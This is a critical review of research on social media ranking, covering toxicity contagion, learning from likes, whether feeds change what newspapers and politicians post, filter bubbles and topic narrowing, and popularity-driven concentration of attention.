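Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, measured what people wrote. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After recording everyone's activity for two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without telling them. Over six weeks it hid about 7% of the posts and comments that group would have seen in their browsers, which reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

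The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, but did not change significantly on YouTube. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious, and they kept this finding in a May 2026 revision.

Another possible explanation is that the extension changed which posts people could reply to. The researchers left likes and reposts out of this measure because people can't like or repost something the extension has hidden. But people can't reply to hidden posts either, and the measure includes replies. If someone who answers insults with insults sees fewer insults, their average post will become politer even if their temper stays the same. Looking only at posts that people started themselves would help separate the two explanations.

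Two much larger trials found that filtering offensive content did not significantly change how much people posted or how often they posted something offensive. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, studied 100,000 users in each trial on Nextdoor, where people join under their real names and talk to their neighbours. The first trial, in 2022, tested a filter that hid offensive comments only after somebody had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

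The 95% cut in the Nextdoor trial took far less out of people's feeds than the browser extension's 73% cut. In the Nextdoor control group, about one post or comment in 760 was offensive by the filter's standard, whereas the extension hid one in fifteen. People also wrote so few offensive comments that, by a rough calculation from the published averages, the trial could easily have missed a 25% fall in such comments. The Nextdoor result is therefore good evidence that removing a few very offensive posts changes little, but it doesn't rule out the effect that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found.

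The Bluesky experiment by Brady's team changed feeds much more, but engagement ranking didn't significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). It did lead them to see their network as more hostile to the other party. That might eventually affect behaviour, but eight weeks was too short to tell.

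The effect was 0.13 standard deviations on both Facebook and Twitter, and the Bluesky experiment could have missed an effect that small. The results are therefore all consistent with people posting slightly more hostile content after seeing hostile posts. Such a small effect on tone gives little reason to expect a large effect on topics, although none of these experiments measured topics.

### Learning from likes

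People can also learn from the reaction to their own posts. In the simplest model of learning from rewards, a person expects a certain number of likes, *V*, from each kind of post and revises that number after every attempt:

new V = V + α(R − V)

Here *R* is the number of likes the post received, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the user learns. Suppose a user expects 10 likes each for a post explaining a school budget and a post attacking the people who want to cut it. The attack gets 60 likes and the explanation gets 5. If α is 0.2, the user now expects 20 likes for the next attack and 9 for the next explanation. This gives the user a reason to write more attacks, even without having seen anyone else's.

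Ranking affects *R* because a post that the platform shows to ten times as many people will usually get more likes, even if each reader likes it no better than before. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a mathematical model of this kind of feedback loop between ranking and users' behaviour. In the model, giving likes or reshares more weight in the ranking amplifies misinformation. But people can learn what to post from likes in a chronological feed too, so evidence of such learning does not by itself show that ranking affects what they post.

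In the best-known study of this kind of learning, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They found that people who received likes and reposts for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again.

It's impossible to tell from tweets alone what caused this. A court ruling that infuriates a whole community will bring an angry tweet plenty of likes and also give the person who wrote it a reason to be angry the next day. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, which found effects in the same direction but involved only 240 people in total.

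The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* reports that people in the same study also learned from their friends and followers how much outrage is normal. Which influence matters more seems to depend on the network. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that people in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes. Members of more moderate networks responded more, which led some of them to express more outrage. If that holds generally, rewards have their largest effect on people who aren't yet angry.

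It is less certain that outrage gets rewarded, at least for politicians. PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* describes an analysis of American legislators' Facebook and Twitter posts that measured visibility by likes, shares and comments. Uncivil posts were generally less visible, particularly when they came from legislators at the ideological extremes. Posts with low-credibility information were more visible, but only for Republicans. A Republican who learned from these responses alone would therefore become politer and less accurate. Incivility isn't quite the same as outrage, since a politician can be furious about a hospital closure without insulting anybody, so these findings don't contradict the 2021 study.

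Rewards can also steer people towards a public issue. In *How Politicians Learn from Citizens’ Feedback*, Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens collected 1.5 million tweets that Spanish members of parliament wrote over three years, and used a language model to identify those about gender issues. They found that politicians paid more attention to issues that had earned them likes and retweets. Women got relatively more of this feedback than men for tweeting about gender, so learning from it would lead the two groups to tweet about increasingly different subjects. Parliament as a whole might then cover a wider range of subjects, even if each politician covered a narrower one.

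### When a platform changes its ranking for everyone

Newspapers and political parties have more to gain than most people from learning which posts spread, because their income or votes depend on being seen. Newspapers are also unusually good subjects for research. Most big ones still have a print edition, which no feed ranks, so researchers can compare what a paper posts on Facebook with what it prints.

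In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to show people more high-quality news and fewer uninformative posts. Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the newspapers responded by posting about 30% more news on substantive political issues. Each newspaper's posts also covered a wider range of political viewpoints. A ranked feed can therefore draw publishers towards public affairs, although ranking for engagement may well have the opposite effect.

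In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts from friends, family and groups, and what it called "meaningful social interactions".

Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, notes that this made news much less visible.

Most of what outsiders know about the reaction comes from internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Political parties in Europe had complained to Facebook that the change pushed them towards negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. These complaints are suggestive, but parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negativity. Comparing how negative a party's posts and leaflets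 were before and after the change would give better evidence.

Shen made a similar comparison after Facebook announced on 19 July 2022 that it had reduced political content in people's feeds. Shen matched the print and online headlines of eleven major American newspapers and scored their slant by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress used the same phrases. In the three weeks after the announcement, the average post got 27% fewer views. For stories with partisan print headlines, the gap in slant between the print and online headlines shrank by roughly two-fifths. The emotional tone of the headlines and the number of posts didn't change.

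The slant score is a crude measure. In Shen's own example, the *New York Times* printed "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act" and posted "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act". The printed version scores 0 and the posted one −7.17 (negative scores lean Democratic). Few readers would notice a difference in slant, and some would say that "dismantling" is the more loaded word.

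Online headlines that move closer to print don't necessarily become more moderate, either. Each extra point of slant in a print headline went with 0.34 points online before the announcement and 0.63 afterwards, so stories with partisan phrases in print came to have more partisan headlines online, compared with other stories. The papers seem to have rewritten their headlines less for Facebook once political posts earned less there. That is good evidence that ranking affects what newsrooms produce, but much weaker evidence that ranking had made the headlines more partisan. Shen's estimate that algorithmic changes could remove about 90% of the extra online slant comes from simulations with a model of the market and depends on the same score.

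### Does ranking change the supply of posts?

When a newspaper rewrites a headline to suit Facebook's ranking, people with chronological feeds see the new headline too. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes the supply of posts for everybody, because it rewards some messages and people who post learn which ones spread.

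In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) makes a similar argument about politics. Törnberg argues that radio favoured Franklin Roosevelt's intimate voice, television favoured image and personality, and social media favours threats, enemies and broken taboos, which helps the radical right. In this account, politicians don't have to learn anything, because those who already post in the favoured style get noticed and the others lose visibility. Törnberg says the big experiments on voters "measured the wrong thing".

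A little notation makes the point clearer. Let Y(feed, supply) be the outcome of interest, such as the share of a person's posts that concern their school board. It depends on the person's own feed and on the posts that other people have written. The full effect of ranking is the sum of two parts:

- **Viewer effect:** Y(ranked, supply with ranking) − Y(chronological, supply with ranking)
- **Supply effect:** Y(chronological, supply with ranking) − Y(chronological, supply without ranking)

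The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram measured only the viewer effect, because other people went on writing for ranked feeds. The Indian experiment treated only 1% of users, which left creators' incentives unchanged. Kalra considers this an advantage because it isolates viewers' tastes, but Clementson and Törnberg think this design leaves out the most important effect. The Nextdoor trials have the same limitation. Their filter hid an offensive author's posts from neighbours in the test group whichever group the author was in, so authors in both groups lost the same audience.

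Clementson and Törnberg are right about what these experiments can't detect, but that shows only that a supply effect is possible. It doesn't show whether the effect exists or which way it runs. Since no null result from an experiment on viewers could rule out the theory, it needs to be testable in some other way.

If professional posters didn't change their output after a platform-wide ranking change, that would be evidence against the idea that feeds teach people what to post. The German and American newspapers did change theirs, which supports the idea, but the American papers changed very little. They posted as often as before and in the same emotional tone, although their posts had lost about a quarter of their views.

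The theory would also be weakened if the style that supposedly wins attention didn't do so. The finding that uncivil posts got American legislators less attention counts against Törnberg's claim that social media favours provocation, although the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues found that ranking did favour anger. Neither the legislator finding nor the German result, in which Facebook rewarded substantive news and got more of it, counts against the broader idea that people post more of what is rewarded.

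Another test is whether the same changes happen where there is no ranking. If politicians became equally harsh in parliamentary speeches, in leaflets and on chronological platforms, ranking would be an unlikely cause. Törnberg could reply that politicians carry habits learned on social media into everything else, which would fit the idea that a medium reshapes the whole of politics. But if ranking is responsible, the change should still appear first on the ranked platform, soon after the ranking changes, and most strongly among politicians who depend on that platform for their audience.

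The most convincing test would assign feeds to whole communities. Nextdoor would suit this because people there mostly talk to their neighbours. Researchers could give some neighbourhoods a ranked feed and others a chronological one, which would change both what people see and how their own posts are rewarded. If people in both kinds of neighbourhood were still writing about the same things in the same way after a year, the combined effect on ordinary users would have to be small. The results would be less informative about national politicians, whose audiences are spread across the country.

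### Rewards for issues, institutions and dense writing

Kalra, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, and Grüning and Katsaros all measured toxic or offensive posts, while the 2021 Twitter study measured outrage. Toxicity scores would improve if a person stopped insulting the school board, even if they kept writing about it just as often. Shen's slant score comes a little closer to measuring talk about institutions, because some partisan phrases are the names of laws. But this also makes the score ambiguous, since a headline can become less slanted by naming a law less precisely.

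Only the Spanish and German studies counted posts about public issues. Neither measured how difficult the writing was or whether the posts concerned a particular institution. Still, their results are evidence against the claim that feedback or ranking always draws people away from discussing specific issues.

Whether feeds teach people to post dense writing probably depends largely on who reads it. A lawyer whose followers are mostly lawyers may get more likes for a long thread about a ruling than for a joke about the judge, and so learn to post more long threads.

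Ranked feeds can discourage posts about local institutions, because people see how many likes a post gets, not what share of its readers liked it. Suppose a reporter in Millbrook has 2,000 followers, and 5% of readers like whatever the reporter posts. In a feed that shows posts only to followers, a post about the school board and a post about the president each get 100 likes. A ranked feed might also show the post about the president to 20,000 strangers, since people everywhere have opinions about the president. That post would then get 1,100 likes, while the school board post would still get 100. The reporter would learn that national politics gets eleven times as many likes, although the same share of readers liked each post. Researchers could check whether this happens by applying Garz and Szucs's method to local papers. They would count the papers' posts about councils, courts and school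 boards before and after a ranking change, and compare them with what the papers printed.

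## Do personalised feeds narrow the range of topics each person sees?

Personalised feeds can narrow the range of topics a person sees, and audits of short-video apps have found this happening within a few hundred videos. But people also narrow their own choices without a feed, and a personalised feed can offer more variety than the alternative. Whether researchers find narrowing depends heavily on what they compare the feed with and how finely they divide topics.

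### Opposing views and other subjects

Eli Pariser's filter bubble thesis, set out in a 2011 book and talk, is that personalisation shows people fewer opposing views and fewer subjects. On the second point, he said that personalisation "closes us off to new ideas, subjects, and important information".

Pariser's best-known examples are of the same search giving people different topics. In 2011, two friends searched Google for "Egypt", and only one got prominent links about the revolution then under way. When two people searched for "BP", one got investment news and the other got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five people of different politics and found only minor differences, so Pariser's examples may not have been typical even then.

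A feed can be balanced in its opinions and still cover only one subject. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube on which Americans watched up to five videos about either gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some viewers chose from two recommendations on each side of the issue, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't. Viewers with the balanced recommendations saw both sides of their issue but no videos on any other subject.

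Most research on filter bubbles concerns opinions, and it has found fairly weak effects. In 2015, Eytan Bakshy and colleagues at Facebook found that ranking slightly reduced the amount of news people saw from the other political side, and that people's own choices mattered more. In 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources in Facebook feeds by about a third without measurably changing users' political attitudes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, with 8,883 people in total, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so they can't show what years of slanted recommendations would do. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed showed people more posts from their political opponents than the chronological feed did.

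The claim that personalised feeds narrow the range of topics each person sees has had less attention, although it matters more for whether people hear about energy policy or their school board at all.

### How clicks can shrink a feed

The claim that personalised feeds narrow the range of topics each person sees relies on a feedback loop. When a user clicks on a post, the system raises its estimate of their interest in that topic and shows them more of it, which leads to more clicks.

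Suppose a simple feed shows 100 posts a day, divided equally between energy, schools, football and film. The user clicks on 30% of the energy posts and 20% of the others. Each night, the system divides the next day's feed between the topics in proportion to the clicks each received that day. On the first day the user clicks on an average of 7.5 energy posts and 5 posts on each other topic, so energy gets a third of the second day's feed. The user then clicks on more energy posts, and energy gets 43% of the third day's feed.

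The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing people things outside their known interests. In the right-hand half of the table, the system reserves 20 of the 100 posts for exploration, five for each topic, and divides the other 80 according to clicks.

| Updates | Energy's share, no exploration | Effective number of topics | Energy's share, 20% exploration | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
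| 0 | 25% | 4.0 | 25% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.5 | 51% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.3 | 59% | 3.1 |

Without exploration, energy posts nearly fill the feed after ten updates, even though the user is only 1.5 times as likely to click on an energy post as on any other. With exploration, their share levels off at about 61%.

This system counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic, which is an obvious mistake. A system that corrected for this would learn the true rates of 30% and 20%. But if it then sorted posts by predicted clicks, it would put every energy post first, making the feed even narrower. A penalty for similar posts, like the one in X's published code, works against this.

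### Podcasts on Spotify, articles on WeChat

In April 2019, Spotify began a two-week test of podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each user's home screen showed a shelf of ten podcasts. According to *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a neural network picked the podcasts for about half of the users, based mainly on their music listening. The rest got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

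Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%, entirely because more people tried podcasts. Among people who would have tried them with or without personalisation, it reduced the diversity of categories each person streamed, measured by entropy, by about 11%. Listeners also became about 6% less similar to one another. These effects shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared.

The feedback loop can't have caused this narrowing, because Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts in advance, didn't update them, and hid the shelf once the person had streamed or followed a podcast. One fixed, personalised list was enough to narrow what people listened to, at least for a fortnight. A feed that keeps adapting to people's choices might narrow it further, but the experiment didn't test that.

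A much larger experiment on the Chinese platform WeChat seems to point the other way. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly assigned 2,141,267 users of its Top Stories channel to three groups for two weeks in January 2022. One group got articles picked by an algorithm. The other two got articles their friends had shared, newest first, but only one of these groups saw the friends' names. WeChat gave each article one of 60 topic tags, and the researchers counted an article as novel if the user hadn't clicked on anything with that tag in the previous month.

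Articles that friends shared were about 1.3% more likely than the algorithm's picks to cover topics unfamiliar to the reader. But among the articles people clicked on, the algorithm's picks were 2.8% more likely to cover unfamiliar topics than articles friends had shared without their names attached. The algorithm seems to have picked articles on unfamiliar topics that people were more willing to open. People still generally preferred familiar topics, and the odds of a click on an article about an unfamiliar topic were only about half those for a familiar one.

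Huang and colleagues see this as a challenge to the filter bubble thesis, but their measure of novelty can't show whether a person's reading became broader. If someone discovers gardening on the first day and reads about nothing else for two weeks, every article counts as novel because they read nothing about gardening in the previous month. Their entropy measure has the same weakness, since it adds each new article separately to the previous month's reading. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can get people to try new topics, but they may have dropped old ones at the same time.

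### What automated viewers see

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) audited TikTok in the summer of 2024 using 42 automated accounts, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. When a video matched an account's interest, the account liked it, watched it again and followed its creator. It skipped other videos after watching 5% to 10% of each one.

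The feed usually began to respond within the first 200 videos. Over runs of about a week, gaming videos made up 67% of what the gaming accounts saw, and food videos made up 52% of what the food accounts saw. In five of the gaming runs, food made up only 2% to 4%. Accounts that saw more of their own interest also saw fewer new hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. This may be partly because some runs were longer than others, since the proportion of hashtags that are new falls as an account watches more videos.

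About a third of the gaming accounts' feed was still unrelated to gaming, even though the accounts had liked every gaming video and skipped everything else, which few people would do. The researchers also tried to run accounts with no particular interest, to see what TikTok would show them, but TikTok detected and removed these accounts.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic automated viewers in *PersonaAct*. They trained AI models to copy the viewing habits of two real people and ran them on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 videos, the number of different categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one automated viewer and 40% for the other.

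The researchers then tested how easily a feed could change again. After 400 videos, they reversed each viewer's habits, so that it watched for longest what it had previously skipped, and ran it for another 400. They scored the change in the mix of categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The scores were 0.34 and 0.27 on Bilibili, and 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Even an unchanged feed would score above 0, because two samples of videos differ by chance. If the videos were spread evenly over 100 categories, that score would be about 0.09, so Douyin's feed may hardly have responded to the second viewer's change of habits. With only two viewers, though, it's hard to say how common this is.

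Other feeds can lead people away from the subject they started with. Researchers led by Mert Can Cakmak found that YouTube Shorts tends to steer viewers of political videos towards ordinary entertainment, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025). Such a feed could reduce attention to public issues without a filter bubble, since the user's earlier interest in politics doesn't determine where it leads.

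Any of these results may already be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and that their findings don't stay valid for long.

### A bedtime reminder that changed the feed

A system that rarely shows someone a topic gets little evidence about whether they like it, so it may never correct a wrong guess. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that even a small intervention can break this pattern. In spring 2022, a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Each of these users therefore saw at most one boosted video, on a platform that shows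 the average user about 400 videos a day.

Participants' late-night use rose by 14.75% that week and was still higher than the comparison group's eight weeks later. The mix of topics in their feeds also changed.

| Category | Share of recommendations, comparison group | Relative change over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.58% |
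| Civic news | 4.85% | −0.94% |
| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | −1.29% |
| Books and reading | 1.26% | −2.41% |

These changes are small. Games, for instance, rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. The feeds didn't become narrower overall. A rough calculation from the published averages for all 38 categories gives an effective number of categories of about 29 for both groups. A measure of diversity alone would therefore not have shown the shift from news and books to games and anime, which matters for public discussion.

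Luo and colleagues think the system learned from people's reactions to the boosted videos that it had been showing them too little celebrity entertainment. But games gained far more than celebrity entertainment did, which is odd if the system was learning about a taste for celebrities. The people who stayed up later may instead have been shown the kind of videos the platform recommends at three in the morning, since its ranking depends partly on the time of day. The margins of error also seem to have been calculated as if each day of a person's viewing were independent evidence, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

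### Narrowing without an algorithm

People can narrow their own choices too. In 2014, Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that people choosing films watched increasingly similar ones even if they didn't follow recommendations. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a simulation to explain why. Each simulated user tries 20 of 200 items, one at a time. The items are arranged in a circle, with similar ones close together. Users learn how much they like an item only by trying it, which also changes how much they expect to like similar items.

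For example, in a version with four podcasts, a listener tries one about the Roman Republic. Its two neighbours on the circle are about the Roman Empire and ancient Greece, and the podcast on the far side is about football. The listener starts out expecting a value of 0 from each. If the first podcast turns out to be worth 0.5, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.5, the listener then expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the football podcast, and so chooses another podcast about ancient history.

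If the first podcast is worth −0.5, the expected values are −0.25 for the neighbouring ancient history podcasts and −0.125 for football, so a listener who doesn't mind risk switches to football. But trying the first podcast also reduced the listener's uncertainty about its neighbours more than about football. A sufficiently cautious listener will therefore choose another ancient history podcast despite having disliked the first.

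In this model, users learn from recommendations how good each item generally is. This gives them a reason to try items unlike those they know, so each user's choices are more varied than without recommendations. Users also become more alike, because they all learn about the same good items.

Among users in the model who don't mind risk and get no recommendations, those with the most varied choices tend to be less happy, because they keep trying things they dislike and moving on.

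The model shows why a narrowing in a person's range of topics over a year on TikTok isn't enough to blame TikTok, since some of the narrowing might have happened anyway. It doesn't show that ranked feeds broaden people's choices, because its recommender has full information about the quality of every item and only gives advice, whereas a ranked feed learns from clicks and determines what appears on the screen.

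### Compared with what?

Whether a feed narrows someone's range of topics depends on what they would have read without it. A feed with an effective number of six topics would halve the range of someone who would otherwise have read a newspaper with twelve, but double the range of someone who would have searched for the same three things every day.

On Netflix, the estimated effect of personalisation on the diversity of viewing depends on what it is compared with. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a statistical model of two million American users to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its personalised recommendations. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and hardly increase its overall diversity. Recommending whatever is popular would cut viewing by 12% and make it much less diverse.

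The Spotify experiment also compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, and personalisation narrowed what each listener streamed. This is compatible with the Netflix result if overall diversity there means diversity across the whole audience, which personalisation also increased on Spotify. A list of popular items shows everyone the same things, but they may cover several categories.

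The answer can also change when a feed is compared with what a person would choose for themselves. Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a study of YouTube, said someone who followed the site's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than in their normal use. His comparison is about radical content, but a feed could also show people a wider range of topics than they would choose. For example, a cycling enthusiast who searches for "gravel bikes" every evening might see more variety by watching what the feed recommends.

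Few people would want a random feed, although it seems like a neutral standard for comparison. In Kalra's experiment in India, people with near-random recommendations viewed 14% fewer posts. A random feed could therefore cover more topics in the same number of posts and still show someone fewer topics in a week.

A chronological feed is the most relevant comparison for laws that let people turn personalisation off. Its variety depends on whom the user follows and how often those accounts post. Ranking might add variety for someone who follows forty physicists, by bringing in posts from strangers, but reduce it for someone who follows a city's newspapers, councillors and theatres.

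People who worry that the public has lost a shared set of subjects naturally compare feeds with newspapers. A local paper puts the council meeting and the opera review in front of every reader, but many turn straight to the sport. It would therefore be unfair to compare everything a newspaper prints with only the posts that people click on in a feed. The WeChat results show that measuring what people see and measuring what they click on can even lead to opposite conclusions.

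### Narrowing inside a topic

Broad categories can hide a lot of narrowing. Spotify used only thirteen, including "News & Politics". Someone who switched from podcasts about courts, energy, schools and elections to a single show about elections could stay entirely within that category, in which case their entropy would be 0 before and after the switch.

A person's total entropy is the sum of two parts:

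H(total) = H(between categories) + Σ p × H(within category)

where *p* is the share of attention that goes to each category. Take someone who divides their attention equally between politics and sport, and within each of these between four equally popular subtopics. The effective number of subtopics is 8. If they end up following one court case and one football club, it falls to 2. But the effective number of categories is 2 both times, so a researcher who recorded only categories would report no change.

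*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports this kind of narrowing in a simulation where AI models played the users. One user started with an interest in history and watched a video about Soviet leaders. It then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders.

Finer categories help only if the measure is also sensible. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) sorts videos into categories at three levels of detail. It measures filter bubbles by comparing the proportion of categories a person has interacted with to the median user's proportion. Over seven days, this measure stayed stable for active users and rose for people who watched fewer than three videos a day. But people who watch so little can't cover many categories, whatever the feed shows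 them. And if everyone's range shrank together, the median would shrink too, so the measure might not change.

Narrowing within a topic isn't necessarily bad for public discussion. It could even lead to more discussion of specific issues and institutions, which ranked feeds supposedly discourage. For example, someone whose feed shrinks from general news to only the Millbrook school board will see very few topics, but will probably know when the board next meets.

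## Do ranked feeds draw many people to the same few things?

Ranked feeds can draw many people to the same few things, especially if they rank posts by their existing popularity. Experiments support the separate steps of this process, showing that people follow others' choices and pick more of what appears at the top of a list. But most of the evidence on what happens to a whole population over time comes from simulations, whose results differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about people's tastes.

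Feeds can make users more alike in two ways. A feed can promote posts because they are popular, which makes them more popular. It can also estimate users' tastes from behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced, so the estimates partly reflect what it showed them.

### The same music chart, eight times

When a song becomes a hit, it's hard to tell whether people liked it or copied one another, because we can't rerun events to see if it would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by having eight separate groups choose from the same songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to a site where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs.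 The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

The team ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first version, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column ranked by popularity, with the most downloaded songs at the top.

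The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song gets them all. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who couldn't see the counts. The ranked column increased inequality further.

Success also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured this as the average gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. That gap was larger than the one between two random halves of the group that saw no counts, and it grew when songs were listed in order of popularity. The songs that the group without counts downloaded most never did very badly in the other worlds, and those it downloaded least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

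The average song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first version and 21 in the second, so a few lucky early downloads could noticeably change its place. If feeds work like this chart, the court case everybody is discussing may be prominent partly because of who happened to open the app first.

The comparison between the grid and the column is weaker than the rest of the evidence because the two versions had different participants. The grid's participants were 36% female and the column's were 74%, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The column also combined two influences, the visible download counts and an order based on them.

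*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the chart so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

### How much does a high position help?

Like the music chart, Reddit's r/popular feed showed everyone the same list when researchers studied it. It gathers active posts from across the site and is the front page for visitors without an account. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months from March 2022, then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

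Recent activity kept posts near the top. When a post had twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes as an otherwise similar post, its odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later were 161% higher. With twice as many comments in total, the odds were 92% higher. Posts higher in the feed also gained new comments faster. The rate fell fairly steadily until about rank 80, then dropped sharply.

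This looks like a loop in which comments raise a post's rank and a higher rank brings more comments, but the audit can't show that rank caused the comments, because an interesting post would get both a high rank and many comments. The statistical model also seems to lack something important, because posts with twice the score (upvotes minus downvotes) had 48% *lower* odds of staying in the top 50.

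The same four researchers therefore ran an experiment. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Chan, Saha and colleagues showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that the same post appeared at the top for some people and lower down for others. A post's odds of being picked were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the list than at the top, or 6.6% lower for each place it moved down.

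Participants were mostly unaware of this. Asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% their position.

Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments had no detectable effect, whereas showing download counts alone had made the music chart more unequal. This may be because people can tell little about a song from an unknown band's name, so download counts are useful, but they can see much of a Reddit post's content for themselves. All ten posts had also already reached the front page, so the numbers may not have helped people tell them apart.

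Position alone did little to concentrate attention. The top position received 13.3% of all selections and the tenth received 9.0%. The effective number of positions, calculated from all ten shares, was 9.9, compared with 10 if the shares were equal. Attention is probably less evenly spread in real feeds, since Chan and colleagues showed all ten posts in one screenshot and required people to pick at least one, while someone on a phone can stop after the second post.

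Whether a post gets into the feed at all matters much more than where it ranks. Suppose a feed shows two equally good posts and puts the one with more clicks on top, where it gets 13 clicks an hour while the other gets 9. Luck in the first hour decides which post leads. After a day the leader has 312 clicks and the other has 216, a split of 59% to 41%. But if the feed has room for only one post, the other gets no clicks. On a large platform, most posts don't appear in most people's feeds.

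People on r/popular were looking at the same list, but turnover worked against concentration. A post stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average, and 134,661 different posts reached it during the audit, or about 420 a day. These figures don't measure how many subjects the posts covered. Fifty of them could have been about the same football match, for example.

### Learning from behaviour the system has influenced

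A personalised feed can make people's viewing more alike even if it has no popularity chart. Suppose the system puts a video about a court case near the top of someone's feed, and the person watches it mainly because it is there. The system records an interest in court cases and recommends the video to people with similar histories, some of whom watch it for the same reason. The next round of training then uses all these views as evidence of what people like.

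Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes were fixed. Ten new items were added in every round, and each user picked one item they hadn't tried, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked in their recommendations. The researchers compared several kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that used the exact value each user would get from every item.

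The team measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or about 0.33. The team compared these figures with the ones the ideal recommender produced, which is a sensible baseline because people who really like the same things ought to overlap.

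When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have under an ideal recommender, then drifted back to that level. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, all but the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. That gap kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they chose.

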